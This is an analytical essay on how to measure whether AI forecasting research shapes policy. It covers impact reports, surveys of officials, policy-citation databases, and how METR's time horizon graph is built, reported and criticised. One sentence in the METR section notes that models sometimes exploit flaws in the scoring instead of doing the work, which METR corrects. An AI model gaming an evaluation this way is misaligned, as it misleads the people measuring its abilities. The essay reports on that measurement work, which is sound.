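Lists like this can also leave out genuine uses. The Federal Reserve note takes several of its charts and tables from the OECD's observatory, but the OECD does not list the note. The OECD does list a 2025 World Bank report, which credits both Epoch AI and the OECD for the same figure. If both organisations count that citation, adding their totals would count the figure twice.

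### Why self-reports mislead

An organisation chooses which examples to report, so they may all be true and still give a false impression. Epoch AI names 4 of its 107 mentions, and 2 of those 4 are in official publications. A group with 60 official citations could print the same list as a group with only 2.

The testimonials are selected in a similar way. Epoch AI says it asked "key stakeholders who benefit from our work" how its research had supported them, and that it printed "some of their responses". It therefore left out people whom the research had not helped, and worded the question as if the research had helped everyone it asked. Epoch AI does not say how many people it asked or how many replied.

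Suppose an organisation surveys 200 readers, 40 of whom found its work useful. If half of those 40 reply, but only one in 20 of the other 160 do, then 20 of the 28 replies (71%) will be favourable, even though only 20% of the readers surveyed found the work useful. If the organisation then prints only the ten most favourable replies, the share of satisfied readers will appear to be 100%.

Three of the ten testimonials also come from people whose employers have paid for Epoch AI's work. According to Epoch AI's *Our funding*, Coefficient Giving gave it about $8.6 million in 2025, equivalent to more than four-fifths of the money it raised that year, and another $22.7 million in October 2026. Google DeepMind had commissioned the comparison method that Shah praises. Stanford's AI Index, whose use of the data another testimonial mentions, had also commissioned work from Epoch AI. These testimonials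 may still be sincere. A funder that keeps paying presumably finds the research useful, but it also has a reason to want its past grants to look successful.

None of these accounts describes a failure, such as a briefing that had no effect, an official who misread a chart, or a forecast that encouraged a bad decision. Epoch AI was trying to raise $3 million when it published its 2025 report, and GovAI and IAPS also invite readers to donate. A list of failures would help readers judge the successes, but an organisation that published one when its competitors didn't might lose donations.

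Impact reports can be published without anyone outside the organization checking their numbers. In one GovAI report, the director writes that 74 people took part in its fellowship in 2025, but a later page gives 81.

Testimonials and impact reports can also understate influence. None of Epoch AI's ten testimonials comes from a serving government official, but officials may be reluctant to endorse an outside group in public, and Epoch AI says that it cannot always publish its work for governments on sensitive topics. Its best examples of influence might be ones it cannot disclose.

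### A better survey

A survey could avoid most of these problems by asking about particular decisions. Useful questions would include:

- Which decision were you working on when you used this research?
- What did you write, change or drop because of it, and who could confirm that?
- What source would you have used instead, and would it have led you to the same choice?
- How did the research reach you?
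- When did you last look at this organisation's work and decide not to rely on it?

Asking these questions about the KIRA Center's report on German computing strategy would show whether the conversations it informed concerned a budget, a site or no specific decision. It would also show whether KIRA could have compared Germany with other countries using the Top500 list instead of Epoch AI's data. If KIRA could have done so and given policymakers the same advice, then Epoch AI saved KIRA some work but had little effect on policy.

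A survey's results depend as much on who is asked as on the questions. An independent body would need to choose officials at random from everyone responsible for AI policy, including those who have never heard of the organisation, and publish the response rate. It could also ask about a made-up report to see how many officials claim to have used it.

To take invented numbers, such a survey might reach 400 officials, of whom 60 remember using outside data on AI trends. Perhaps 12 of them can name a decision in which a figure mattered, and 9 of those 12 say they would have found a similar figure elsewhere. That leaves 3 decisions to investigate through documents and interviews. This result is much less impressive than 987,000 website users, but more useful. Even in those 3 cases the influence would be uncertain, because officials can only guess what they would otherwise have done, and they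 may remember as poorly as Weiss's respondents did.

### What local officials believed before and after ChatGPT

Another kind of survey asks officials what they think about AI rather than about the organisations. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-wave survey of elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that polls local officials, drew random samples and received 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two waves, in November 2022. The substantive questions stayed the same, but each wave had a separate sample, so the researchers could not track how individuals' views changed.

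| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| The same, among Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| The same, among Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| AI's effect on the US until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's effect on the US until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

The 18-point rise in support for regulation is too large to be sampling error. Allowing for that error, the rise is between roughly 12 and 24 points. A change in the parties' shares of the sample cannot explain it either, because Republicans, who are less keen on regulation, made up slightly more of the second wave than the first. Support appears to have grown faster among Republicans than among Democrats, but Hatz and colleagues found the difference was not statistically significant.

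The researchers found no significant change in officials' support for any particular policy, such as a tax on robots or stronger antitrust law, or in their expectations of AI's effects by 2050. Across both waves, 83% expected more surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation.

One reason may be that each respondent saw only 5 of the 15 policy questions, which left about 170 answers per question in each wave. By a rough calculation, a survey of that size would reliably detect only shifts of about 15 points or more. The main analysis counted "don't know" answers as neutral. When the researchers instead treated them as missing and estimated what those respondents would have said, the 2023 officials did expect significantly fewer benefits from AI.

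More than half of the officials said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, which suggests there is an audience for outside research. Most also thought their local government was unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years. Hatz and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to state or federal officials, who handle most of the questions that AI forecasters study.

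The survey covered officials' expectations, policies and how prepared they felt, but had no question about where they had learned about AI, so it doesn't show where their beliefs came from. An official who became worried after trying ChatGPT could give the same answers as one who had read a forecast of AI progress or heard a colleague repeat it. The closest thing to a question about sources was a box where respondents could explain their answer about the years to 2100.

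The 18-point rise does not establish that a prominent forecasting report published in early 2023 influenced officials, because the 2022 wave does not show what they would have thought in 2023 without it. Between the waves, several companies released chatbots and image generators, public concern about AI grew, and the number of AI bills in state legislatures rose more than fivefold. The researchers say they cannot rule out influences other than ChatGPT.

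Researchers could learn a little more by interviewing the same officials twice and asking each time what they had read. If forecasts had mattered, officials who saw them should have changed their views more than similar officials who did not. But officials who seek out AI forecasts may already be more worried about AI than their colleagues and quicker to react to a new product. To isolate the effect of the forecasts, researchers would have to choose at random who receives them.

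## Citations in policy documents

A policy citation is a reference to research in a document from a government, parliament, international body or think tank. It leaves a written record, whereas surveys depend on what officials remember. Two commercial databases, Overton and Altmetric, find these references automatically, and researchers have used them to compare fields of science, political parties and countries. Both work best with journal articles. AI forecasters publish much of their work as web pages, charts and datasets, so the databases can miss work that officials rely on heavily. They can also count references that didn't influence anyone.

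### How Overton finds a citation

Overton launched in 2019 and collects only policy documents. It now lists more than 22 million from over 2,700 sources, each usually one organisation's website. Altmetric tracks online attention more broadly, including news stories, social media posts and policy documents.

Overton's staff begin by choosing websites with documents "written primarily for or by policymakers" from organisations that explicitly aim to influence government policy through research. Overton can generally recognise such an organisation by how often government documents already in its database cite it.

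Software then downloads documents from each site, keeping reports, policy briefs, working papers and testimony. Overton leaves out most news articles, statistical tables, anything behind a login, and interactive websites that offer nothing to download. It also doesn't specifically seek out primary legislation. A count of policy citations therefore mostly covers documents related to a law, and could easily miss a figure that legislators copied into the law itself.

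Policy documents often have no bibliography, and their authors follow no single referencing style. Overton's *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?* describes how the software copes with this:

1. It splits the text into chunks, usually paragraphs.
2. It gives each chunk points for features such as italics, author names, journal names and phrases like "et al."
3. If the points add up to more than a set threshold, it tries to extract the title, source and year.
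4. It searches for those details in Crossref, a registry of scholarly works, and in Overton's own collection of policy documents.
5. It compares the results with the original paragraph and accepts a match that is similar enough.

This method can match a scholarly work only if the work has a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that its publisher registers. Stricter thresholds produce fewer false matches but miss more real references. Overton aims to find at least 80% of references to scholarly works, with at least 98% of its matches correct. Software that just met both targets would find 800 of 1,000 such references and produce about 16 false matches. For English-language sources that cite journal articles, Overton usually finds at least 95% of the references.

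The database has grown so fast that citation trends are hard to interpret. In *Science cited in policy documents*, Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024) used a June 2020 version with 2.73 million documents, 14.5% of which cited at least one scientific publication. By June 2025 there were 17.5 million documents, and in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026) found scholarly references in 7.7% of them. The number of documents with scholarly references had therefore risen from roughly 400,000 to 1.35 million, so a research group's policy citations could have tripled over those five years without the group becoming more popular with officials. Tracking the share of documents on AI that cite the group, using the same set of websites each year, would be safer.

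Duplicates can also inflate a count. According to Overton's *How we disambiguate policy documents*, a report appears twice if two organisations host it, which often happens when a government department commissions a think tank.

### How rare policy citations are

Most research papers never appear in a policy document. The earliest large counts used Altmetric. Murat and colleagues report that one found policy citations for 0.32% of papers published from 2000 to 2014, and another for 1.12% of papers from 2012 to 2018. Counts using Overton are higher. Fang and colleagues found that policy documents had cited 3.9% of 18.3 million papers from 2010 to 2019, and *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022) gives nearly 5% for all items with a DOI in Scopus, a large index of academic literature. The counts cover different papers and years, but much of the gap probably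 comes from how many policy documents each database had collected.

The share also varies a great deal by field:

| Field | Papers with at least one policy citation |
|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 12.34% |
| Life and earth sciences | 5.96% |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 5.72% |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.93% |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.62% |

A computer science paper with a single policy citation is in the top 1% of its field, while a social science paper with one is in the top eighth. AI forecasting falls between the two fields, since a paper on training compute resembles computer science and an expert survey resembles social science. The same citation count could therefore seem remarkable or ordinary, depending on the comparison group.

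Computer scientists also publish much of their work in conference proceedings. Fang and colleagues found that policy documents had cited only about 0.4% of proceedings papers, compared with 4.4% of journal articles and 8% of reviews. The share of papers cited also varied with age, from 6.47% for papers published in 2010 to 0.78% for those published in 2019, which were at most 18 months old when the researchers counted.

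Policy documents vary widely in how much research they cite. Murat and colleagues found that more than 92% contain no scholarly references, while one contains 14,633. A few very long reports can therefore supply a large part of any group's citations, and the lack of a citation is weak evidence that research had no influence.

### Party and country

For a 2025 paper in *Science*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang compared the research that Democrats and Republicans cite. According to The Journalist's Resource's *Study reveals stark divide in how Democrats and Republicans cite science*, they used 49,345 reports and hearing records from congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 ideological think tanks. They matched 424,199 scientific references in these documents to a database of publications. Democratic-controlled committees were 1.8 times as likely to cite science as Republican-controlled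 ones, and left-leaning think tanks were five times as likely to cite it as right-leaning ones.

Part of this gap could arise because committees deal with different subjects. To reduce that problem, the researchers followed the same committees through changes in party control. When control passed from Republicans to Democrats, a committee cited science an average of 196 more times in the next congressional term. An earlier draft, *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2024), checked the two terms before each switch and found no similar jump, so the rise does not seem to have been under way already. The available research cannot have changed much on the day control changed. A forecasting group's citations could likewise rise or fall after an election with no change in the quality of its work.

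Only 5% to 6% of the cited papers appeared in documents from both sides. The researchers also compared two think-tank documents on the minimum wage, one from each side, and found that only one of the 62 papers cited appeared in both.

Some of this separation is unavoidable, because a paper with one citation cannot have been cited by both sides. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, therefore looked only at papers with at least two policy citations. Of these, 6.70% had been cited by both sides. To estimate the share expected by chance, they shuffled the party labels at random while keeping the number of citations the same, and got 14.08%.

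The chance figure is well below 50% because one side makes most of the citations. Suppose that 90% of citations come from the left and that a paper has two. If party didn't affect which papers people cite, the probability of one citation from each side would be 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. The observed share of 6.7% was about half of what chance would produce, so the parties draw on different research, but their preferences account for much less of the separation than one would infer from the 6.7% alone.

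In computer science, papers cited by both sides were only 20–25% as common as expected by chance. Across all fields, such papers were older than those cited by only one side, less often preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and cited much more by other scientists. If these features help a paper get cited by both sides, AI forecasts would be at a disadvantage, because they tend to be recent and many are preprints. Furnas and Wang do not claim that the features have this effect, because their results are correlations.

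They also assigned each committee document to the party with a majority in that chamber. But a hearing record can include testimony from witnesses the minority invited, so a "Republican" citation may come from a Democrat's witness. The choice of witnesses matters a good deal for AI. According to the policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), industry supplied 37% of the witnesses who spoke about AI in congressional hearings in 2025, and academia 15%.

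Outside the United States, the main divide is between rich and poor countries. *Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources* (Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger, 2026) covers 1.2 million government documents from 2000 to 2024, each with at least one reference. About 43% of the scholarly works these documents cited had an author at an American institution. When African governments cited policy documents, only 13.2% of those citations were to documents from their own country, compared with 73% for a group of mostly Western European countries. Thirty countries' policy documents were never cited by another government.

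These patterns favour organisations like Epoch AI and METR, which are American and write in English. Countries with little research of their own on AI may have few alternatives to these organisations' figures, so a citation there could reflect more reliance than one in Washington. But Overton's database is least complete for many of these countries. UPEN, a network of British universities that work with policymakers, points out that research could be very popular with officials in China without Overton's data showing it.

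Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger say they do not aim to measure the direct impact of evidence on policymaking, but their data are useful for deciding what to count. Among documents that cited anything, 52% cited only other policy documents, 24% cited only scholarly works and 24% cited both. Someone who searched only for citations of a forecaster's academic papers would miss any use of the forecaster's research in the 52% that cited only policy documents.

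### Checking citations against real use

Tunn, Alderdice and Knight (2025) tested how well citations reflect the use of their own research unit's work. The British government has funded the unit since 2010 to study the health of mothers and newborn babies and inform policy. For *Evaluating Overton and Altmetric as tools for tracking healthcare research use*, they searched Overton and Altmetric for the unit's 110 articles, and Tunn read every document the searches returned.

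Overton returned 188 documents. The researchers removed duplicates, journal articles, indexing errors and references they could not verify, which left 115. In 14 of the discarded documents, the article appeared only in a list of evidence the authors had decided not to use. Altmetric returned 71 documents, most of which Overton had already found, and added 19 to the total. The final count was 134 citations to 43 of the 110 articles.

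Many of these citations supplied background, such as a statistic about the children of active fathers. A few backed a specific recommendation, as when one document cited a study of newborns with Covid in support of guidance to keep mothers and babies together. Tunn and colleagues did not find out whether any of the 134 citations changed what a government or hospital did, and they say finding out would probably require talking to policymakers.

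They knew of one clear policy change that neither database recorded. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, had asked the unit to study the check-up that new mothers should receive six weeks after giving birth. The unit found that provision was uneven and reported this privately. After a meeting with the doctors' association in 2019, the check-up became an essential service in family doctors' contracts, with £12 million of extra funding. The requirement took effect in 2020, more than a year before the journal article appeared. By March 2025 the article still had no policy citations.

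Influence is hardest to measure with citation data when officials see the results before there is anything to cite. Forecasting groups that brief governments or do confidential work for them face this problem.

The median delay between an article's publication and its citation was 183 weeks, or three and a half years. In that time, training compute would increase about 280 times at Epoch AI's estimated growth rate of fivefold a year, so officials who took that long to cite an AI forecast would be relying on very old numbers. Policy on AI may move faster than policy on childbirth, and the unit's more recent articles, many of them about Covid, had a median delay of 47 weeks. But most of these were less than two years old, so slower citations had not yet had time to appear.

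Szomszor and Adie (2022) report a more favourable test in *Overton*, which shares its name with the company Adie founded. They compared policy citations with the outcomes British researchers report to their funders, and with the scores expert panels gave in 2014 to universities' accounts of their impact. Citations agreed with the researchers' reports, and in some disciplines they rose with the panels' scores.

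This shows that the database captures something that researchers and experts also recognise as impact, but the tests are not fully independent. Many universities had listed policy citations as evidence in the accounts that the panels scored. If panels gave credit for those citations, the scores and the citation counts would rise together even if no citation had ever affected a decision. Agreement with researchers' own reports has a similar weakness, since a researcher may learn of an "outcome" by finding a citation.

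Other researchers have assembled their data by hand instead of using databases. Szomszor and Adie mention one example, a 2018 study of obesity policy in Australia by Newson and colleagues. This approach takes much longer, but it lets researchers include documents that no database holds and read each reference in context, which Tunn and colleagues found they had to do anyway.

### Forecasts that the software cannot match

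AI forecasting has problems that a health research unit mostly avoids. The unit's researchers write journal articles, each with a DOI. Forecasters publish in many forms, and Overton's rules treat them differently:

| What the forecaster publishes | What an official might write | Would Overton make the link? |
|---|---|---|
| A journal article | A footnote with authors and title | Usually |
| A preprint outside Crossref | The same kind of footnote | Only if Overton has it as a policy document |
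| A report on the group's own website | A footnote with the title | Only if Overton collects from that website |
| An interactive chart or dataset | A source line beneath a figure | Probably not |
| A figure given in a briefing | The figure alone | No |

Preprints are a particular difficulty because many AI researchers post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive that registers its DOIs with an agency called DataCite instead of Crossref. A preprint can therefore have a DOI and still not appear in a search of Crossref. The paper will get a Crossref DOI if a journal later publishes it, but many forecasts are out of date by then.

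Whether Overton includes a report from a group's own website depends on whether it considers the group policy-focused. Its definition refers to organisations that explicitly aim to influence government policy. A think tank that campaigns for new rules on AI clearly qualifies, but a forecasting group that refuses to make recommendations may not. The forecasting group could still be included if government documents cited it often, but officials would need to know its work well first. A comparison of citations could therefore favour the think tank even if officials used both organisations' work equally.

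An investigator can get around some of this by searching the full text of policy documents for an organisation's name. This would find, for example, the source line crediting Epoch AI in the Federal Reserve's note on AI competition. But the search only matches text, and United Nations University, which built a tool on Overton's data, found that short acronyms produced unintended matches. "METR" would be a troublesome search term because *metr* is Polish for "metre". "Epoch" is an ordinary English word and, in machine learning, also means one pass through the training data. Someone would have to read the results and remove the false matches, as Tunn did.

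Even a perfect text search finds only documents that name the forecasting organisation. Officials often take its figures from another publication and cite that publication instead.

### From Epoch AI to the AI Index

Stanford University's AI Index is one of the publications that spread Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI's staff keep a list of "notable" AI models, which they select by hand for reasons such as record performance, historical importance or many citations. Stanford copied the list on February 12, 2026, and used it to compare countries in the research chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026*. By this count, the United States produced 50 notable models in 2025, China 30 and South Korea 5.

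The chart of these figures lists Epoch AI as its source. The surrounding text includes a warning that the list is not a census, and a footnote gives the counting rule: a model counts towards a country if at least one author of its paper works at an institution there, so some models count twice. The page of highlights at the start of the chapter includes the figures of 50 and 30 but omits Epoch AI and the warnings.

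In its coverage of the Stanford report, The Next Web (2026) repeated the figures of 50 American and 30 Chinese models. It added that China's count had doubled from 15 the year before and that America's had also grown. But according to the Index itself, the number of new models fell in 2025 in every major region.

The reporter had probably compared the new figure with the one in the previous year's Index. The two figures are not comparable, because Epoch AI adds older models to its list as it learns of them, which raises the counts for past years. The Index warns about this in a footnote, but a reader who saw only the headline numbers would miss it. An official who relied on the article would believe that China's output had doubled, when Epoch AI's data showed that it had fallen.

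If a ministry used the model counts in a paper on competing with China, its footnote would probably name Stanford or The Next Web. A citation database would then not credit Epoch AI, whose staff decided which models to count.

The same thing could happen with other parts of the Index. Its policy chapter uses Epoch AI's data to count AI supercomputers that governments own or help fund. The highlights report that the count for Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 to 44 between 2018 and 2025, but omit China, which had 85. The chapter also charts a much longer list of Epoch AI's models, with 1,618 from the United States and 849 from China, which according to Stanford HAI includes smaller and less prominent models. A government paper that cited "the AI Index" for the American lead could be using either of two Epoch AI datasets with quite different numbers.

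Most of these figures describe the past or present, but the research chapter also includes a forecast, Epoch AI's projection that developers could run out of human-written training data between 2026 and 2032. The Index attributes the projection to Epoch AI and says the dates depend on certain assumptions.

Researchers can partly trace the indirect routes from research to policy. University of Manchester Library's *What are policy citations and how can I use them?* describes second-order citations, in which research reaches a policy document through a think tank or NGO. Tunn and colleagues counted similar citations for their health research unit. They found 671 citations in later policy documents to the documents that Overton had identified, but did not check whether any of those later documents had used the unit's results.

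Counting every government document that cites the Index would greatly overcount citations of Epoch AI's work. The Index runs to 423 pages and covers medicine, education and public opinion as well as AI models, so many officials will be citing it for material unrelated to Epoch AI. Suppose that 5 government documents cite Epoch AI directly and 40 others cite the Index, 12 of them for a figure based on Epoch AI's data. A search for direct citations would find 5 documents, and adding every document that cites the Index would bring the total to 45. Finding the correct total, 17, requires opening all 40 documents, identifying the figure each one uses, and looking up its source in the Index.

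### Counting references by hand

An investigator can count the references in a single important document without using the databases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is an obvious candidate because it has a long reference list and covers the pace of AI progress, the forecasters' main subject. In it, a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviews the evidence on advanced AI for governments.

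The result would depend heavily on the counting rule. A strict and repeatable rule would count each entry in the reference list once if a forecasting organisation is its author or publisher, however many times the text refers to it. The investigator would name the organisations in advance, for example Epoch AI, METR, AI Impacts, the Forecasting Research Institute and the AI Futures Project. Several kinds of entry would still need a decision:

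- METR also publishes safety evaluations of particular models, which are not forecasts. A count of references to forecasting organisations would include them, but a count of references to forecasting research would not.
- A joint publication by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute should add one to the total, not two.
- An entry for the AI Index would count for nothing under the strict rule, even if the text used it for one of Epoch AI's figures. A separate count of these second-hand references would show how much the strict rule misses.
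- Staff sometimes publish papers with university colleagues under their own names. The investigator could include a paper if it lists the organisation as an author's employer, but would have to look up each one.

The total would be hard to interpret without a comparison, since thirty references would be 10% of a list of 300 but 2% of a list of 1,500. Counting by the same rule in the previous edition would show whether the share was growing. Counting references to another group of organisations, such as university departments that study AI policy, would show whether forecasters were unusually prominent.

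The number of references to forecasting research in the review would reflect the choices of the experts who wrote it, most of whom are researchers, not officials. These references show that the research has reached an intermediary that governments pay attention to. An investigator would have to find official documents that cite the review and check which passages they rely on to learn whether a government used the research, as with the AI Index.

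## News coverage and the METR time horizon graph

Officials who never read an expert review may still hear about a forecast from a journalist. News stories are easy to find, and comparing them with the original research shows how a result changes as people pass it on. METR's time horizon graph, published in March 2025, is a good example. Within about a year, journalists, investors and AI companies were all paying attention to it, often for opposite reasons.

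### How METR builds the graph

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks such as debugging code, setting up a server or training a small AI model, and records how long they take. When several people complete the same task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, leaving out failed attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. If METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking the task.

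METR then gives an AI model the same tasks, along with software that lets it use tools, and runs each task six times. Staff look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and correct those scores.

Models tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR summarises this pattern with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% towards zero as tasks get longer:

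**Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))**

Here *t* is the length of the task in human time, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. METR chooses the *h* and *b* that best fit each model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%. A hypothetical model with an *h* of four hours and a *b* of 0.7 would have an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, 50% for a four-hour task and 20% for a sixteen-hour task. Its time horizon would therefore be four hours at a 50% success rate but one hour at an 80% rate.

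The 50% chance is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so every doubling takes up the same height, and a straight line means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. In the original graph, the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and published new doubling times beside the old ones. The last column of the table below converts the new doubling times into growth over a year.

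| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth in a year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

In both columns, the first row uses the original estimates for the oldest models, because METR did not retest those models. Some of the apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks, which lowered METR's estimate for one early version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. In March, after publishing these figures, METR also corrected a mistake in its calculations.

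Anyone who extends the graph has to choose one of these rates. Over two years, the slowest multiplies the time horizon by 13 and the fastest by about 300.

By this time the models were becoming too capable for the tasks to measure well. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The revised collection had 31 longer tasks, but METR had timed people on only five of them. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

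METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November. It adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, such as designing a new test for AI models. Progress on tasks a computer can check remained exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful.

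### What readers made of it

In spring 2026, The New York Times published a long article about the graph by Kevin Roose, who had spent an afternoon at METR's office. The Star in Malaysia also ran it, under the title *How do you measure an AI boom?* Roose writes that optimists use the chart to argue that human-level AI is close, while people worried about AI safety use it as evidence of approaching disaster. The article includes several of the caveats: the tasks cover only programming and AI research, the chart does not measure job losses, and one critic, Nathan Witkin, considers the method almost worthless.

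Even so, the article describes the time horizon as the length of task that an AI agent could complete "reliably". The time horizon is based on a 50% success rate, which few people would call reliable.

In The Atlantic, Rogé Karma used METR's time horizon graph as evidence in an article on whether AI investment is a bubble. In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of Sequoia, a leading venture capital firm, extrapolated from METR's seven-month doubling time to predict when agents would complete tasks that take an expert a day, a year and a century.

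That same month, METR published a note by one of the graph's main authors on how people misread it. The table compares readers' conclusions with the cautions in that note and in METR's FAQ.

| Reader | Conclusion | METR's caution |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | The tasks that AI can complete "reliably" double in length about every seven months | The success rate is 50%, and some tasks are worth automating only at 98% or more |
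| The Atlantic | The graph is evidence against an AI bubble | In OpenAI's tests on priced software jobs, a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed |
| Sequoia | Agents will do a year of expert work by 2034 and a century of it by 2037 | Reasonable people could extend the trend quite differently, and none of the tasks involves working with others |
| Company executives, as Roose describes them | AI may replace whole departments | Most jobs do not consist of well-specified tasks that a computer can score |

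Whether Sequoia's forecast has come true depends on what success rate counts as reliable. Grady and Huang expected agents to do a full day of expert work "reliably" by 2028. In February 2026, a month after they wrote, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. That is longer than a working day, so at a 50% success rate the forecast came true two years early. But the 80% horizon that METR published in May, for a newer model, was 3.1 hours, which is still short of a working day.

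The note's author also warns against applying the graph to other kinds of work. METR found that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. A model with a four-hour software horizon might manage only two to six minutes of such work. Officials who are planning for the automation of office jobs would need the computer-use figure, which is much less widely known.

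News coverage can also get simple numbers wrong. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, says that the original graph showed task lengths doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months. Over three years, a four-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 512, compared with about 35 for a seven-month one.

People who know the caveats can still react strongly to a single result. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her forecasts for software "much too conservative", largely because of the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. She added that she did not take the number literally. The estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours, barely above the previous record,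 to 66 hours, far above her forecast for December.

The graph's route into government is much harder to trace than its route to investors. METR's staff talk to policymakers, and advocacy groups have cited the graph in calling for safeguards. Roose quotes a Stanford researcher who calls METR's measurements "hugely influential", but the article does not identify any official decision they affected. Many people in government read the New York Times, so an official could easily have read the article, but readership measures only reach.

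### Fourteen tasks

Some critics think that readers should not draw such conclusions even if they understand the graph. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, points out that the best models that year had horizons of one to four hours, and that only 14 of METR's original tasks fell in that range. A model with a 50% chance of solving each of 14 tasks would solve between 4 and 10 of them about 94% of the time, so luck alone could make one model look much better than another.

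The critique's main example is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It solved about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours, yet METR gave it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down. There were only six of these longer tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and the critic suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model to hack. If so, the graph understated the model's ability because of a safety precaution.

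The subjects of the tasks were also public. A company could raise its model's score by training it on similar problems. It might do so by accident, because programming and machine learning are the skills AI companies most want to improve. The critic does not accuse any company of doing this on purpose.

METR's staff accepted part of this criticism. A METR researcher who helped produce the graph replied that the small number and narrow range of tasks were near the top of a list of reasons people overrate time horizons, and then wrote the January note. The note gives the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 as 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and the researcher admits having no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

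The critic had also suspected that using a logistic curve produced the exponential trend. Another METR employee tested this by fitting a different kind of curve and still found an exponential trend. A reader who estimated the horizons without assuming any particular curve got wider margins of error but a similar trend.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) explains why the trend can be trustworthy even when the individual time horizons are not. The analysis accounts for how much people's times vary and how often they fail. Counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version. An error that doubled every horizon would raise the line on the graph without changing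 its slope.

METR may have given its hardest tasks to its most capable people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and distort the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

The slope is probably the more useful result for policymakers, because it helps them judge whether a rule written today will be out of date in two years. The note's author agrees, and stands by the long-run doubling time and the original forecast that horizons would reach a month of working time (167 hours) around 2030. But news stories tend to follow the release of a new model, so readers most often see the estimate for the newest model, which is the least certain.

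Hours may not be the right unit for comparing models. Across all of METR's original tasks, Opus 4.5 scored about 75%, GPT-5 about 70% and OpenAI's older o3 about 66%. Measured by time horizon, Opus 4.5 scores twice as high as GPT-5 and three times as high as o3. A newspaper could use the same test to report slowing progress by citing the percentages, or runaway progress by citing the hours.

METR has good reason for the conversion because the human times come from real measurements, but equal multiples of human time may not be equally hard steps for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold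 increases. Some of the growth that the graph shows between 2 and 30 minutes may reflect how little harder the tasks become in that range.

Results from inside AI companies also suggest caution about extending the graph to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of METR's graph with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap shows what can happen when readers apply a trend in tidy, self-contained tasks to messier ones. It is not an error in METR's measurements, because other people made the projections, using models' scores on a different index.

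### Whether the graph speeds up AI

Some people who work on AI safety think the graph does more harm than good, even when readers interpret it correctly, because it strengthens the people who are speeding AI up. They argue that the profits from automating work go to AI companies, their investors and their suppliers, while everyone else bears much of the risk. Investors can act on a reliable measure of progress by putting in more money, they say, but the public can do much less with it, and people who use AI every day already have a fair idea of what it can do.

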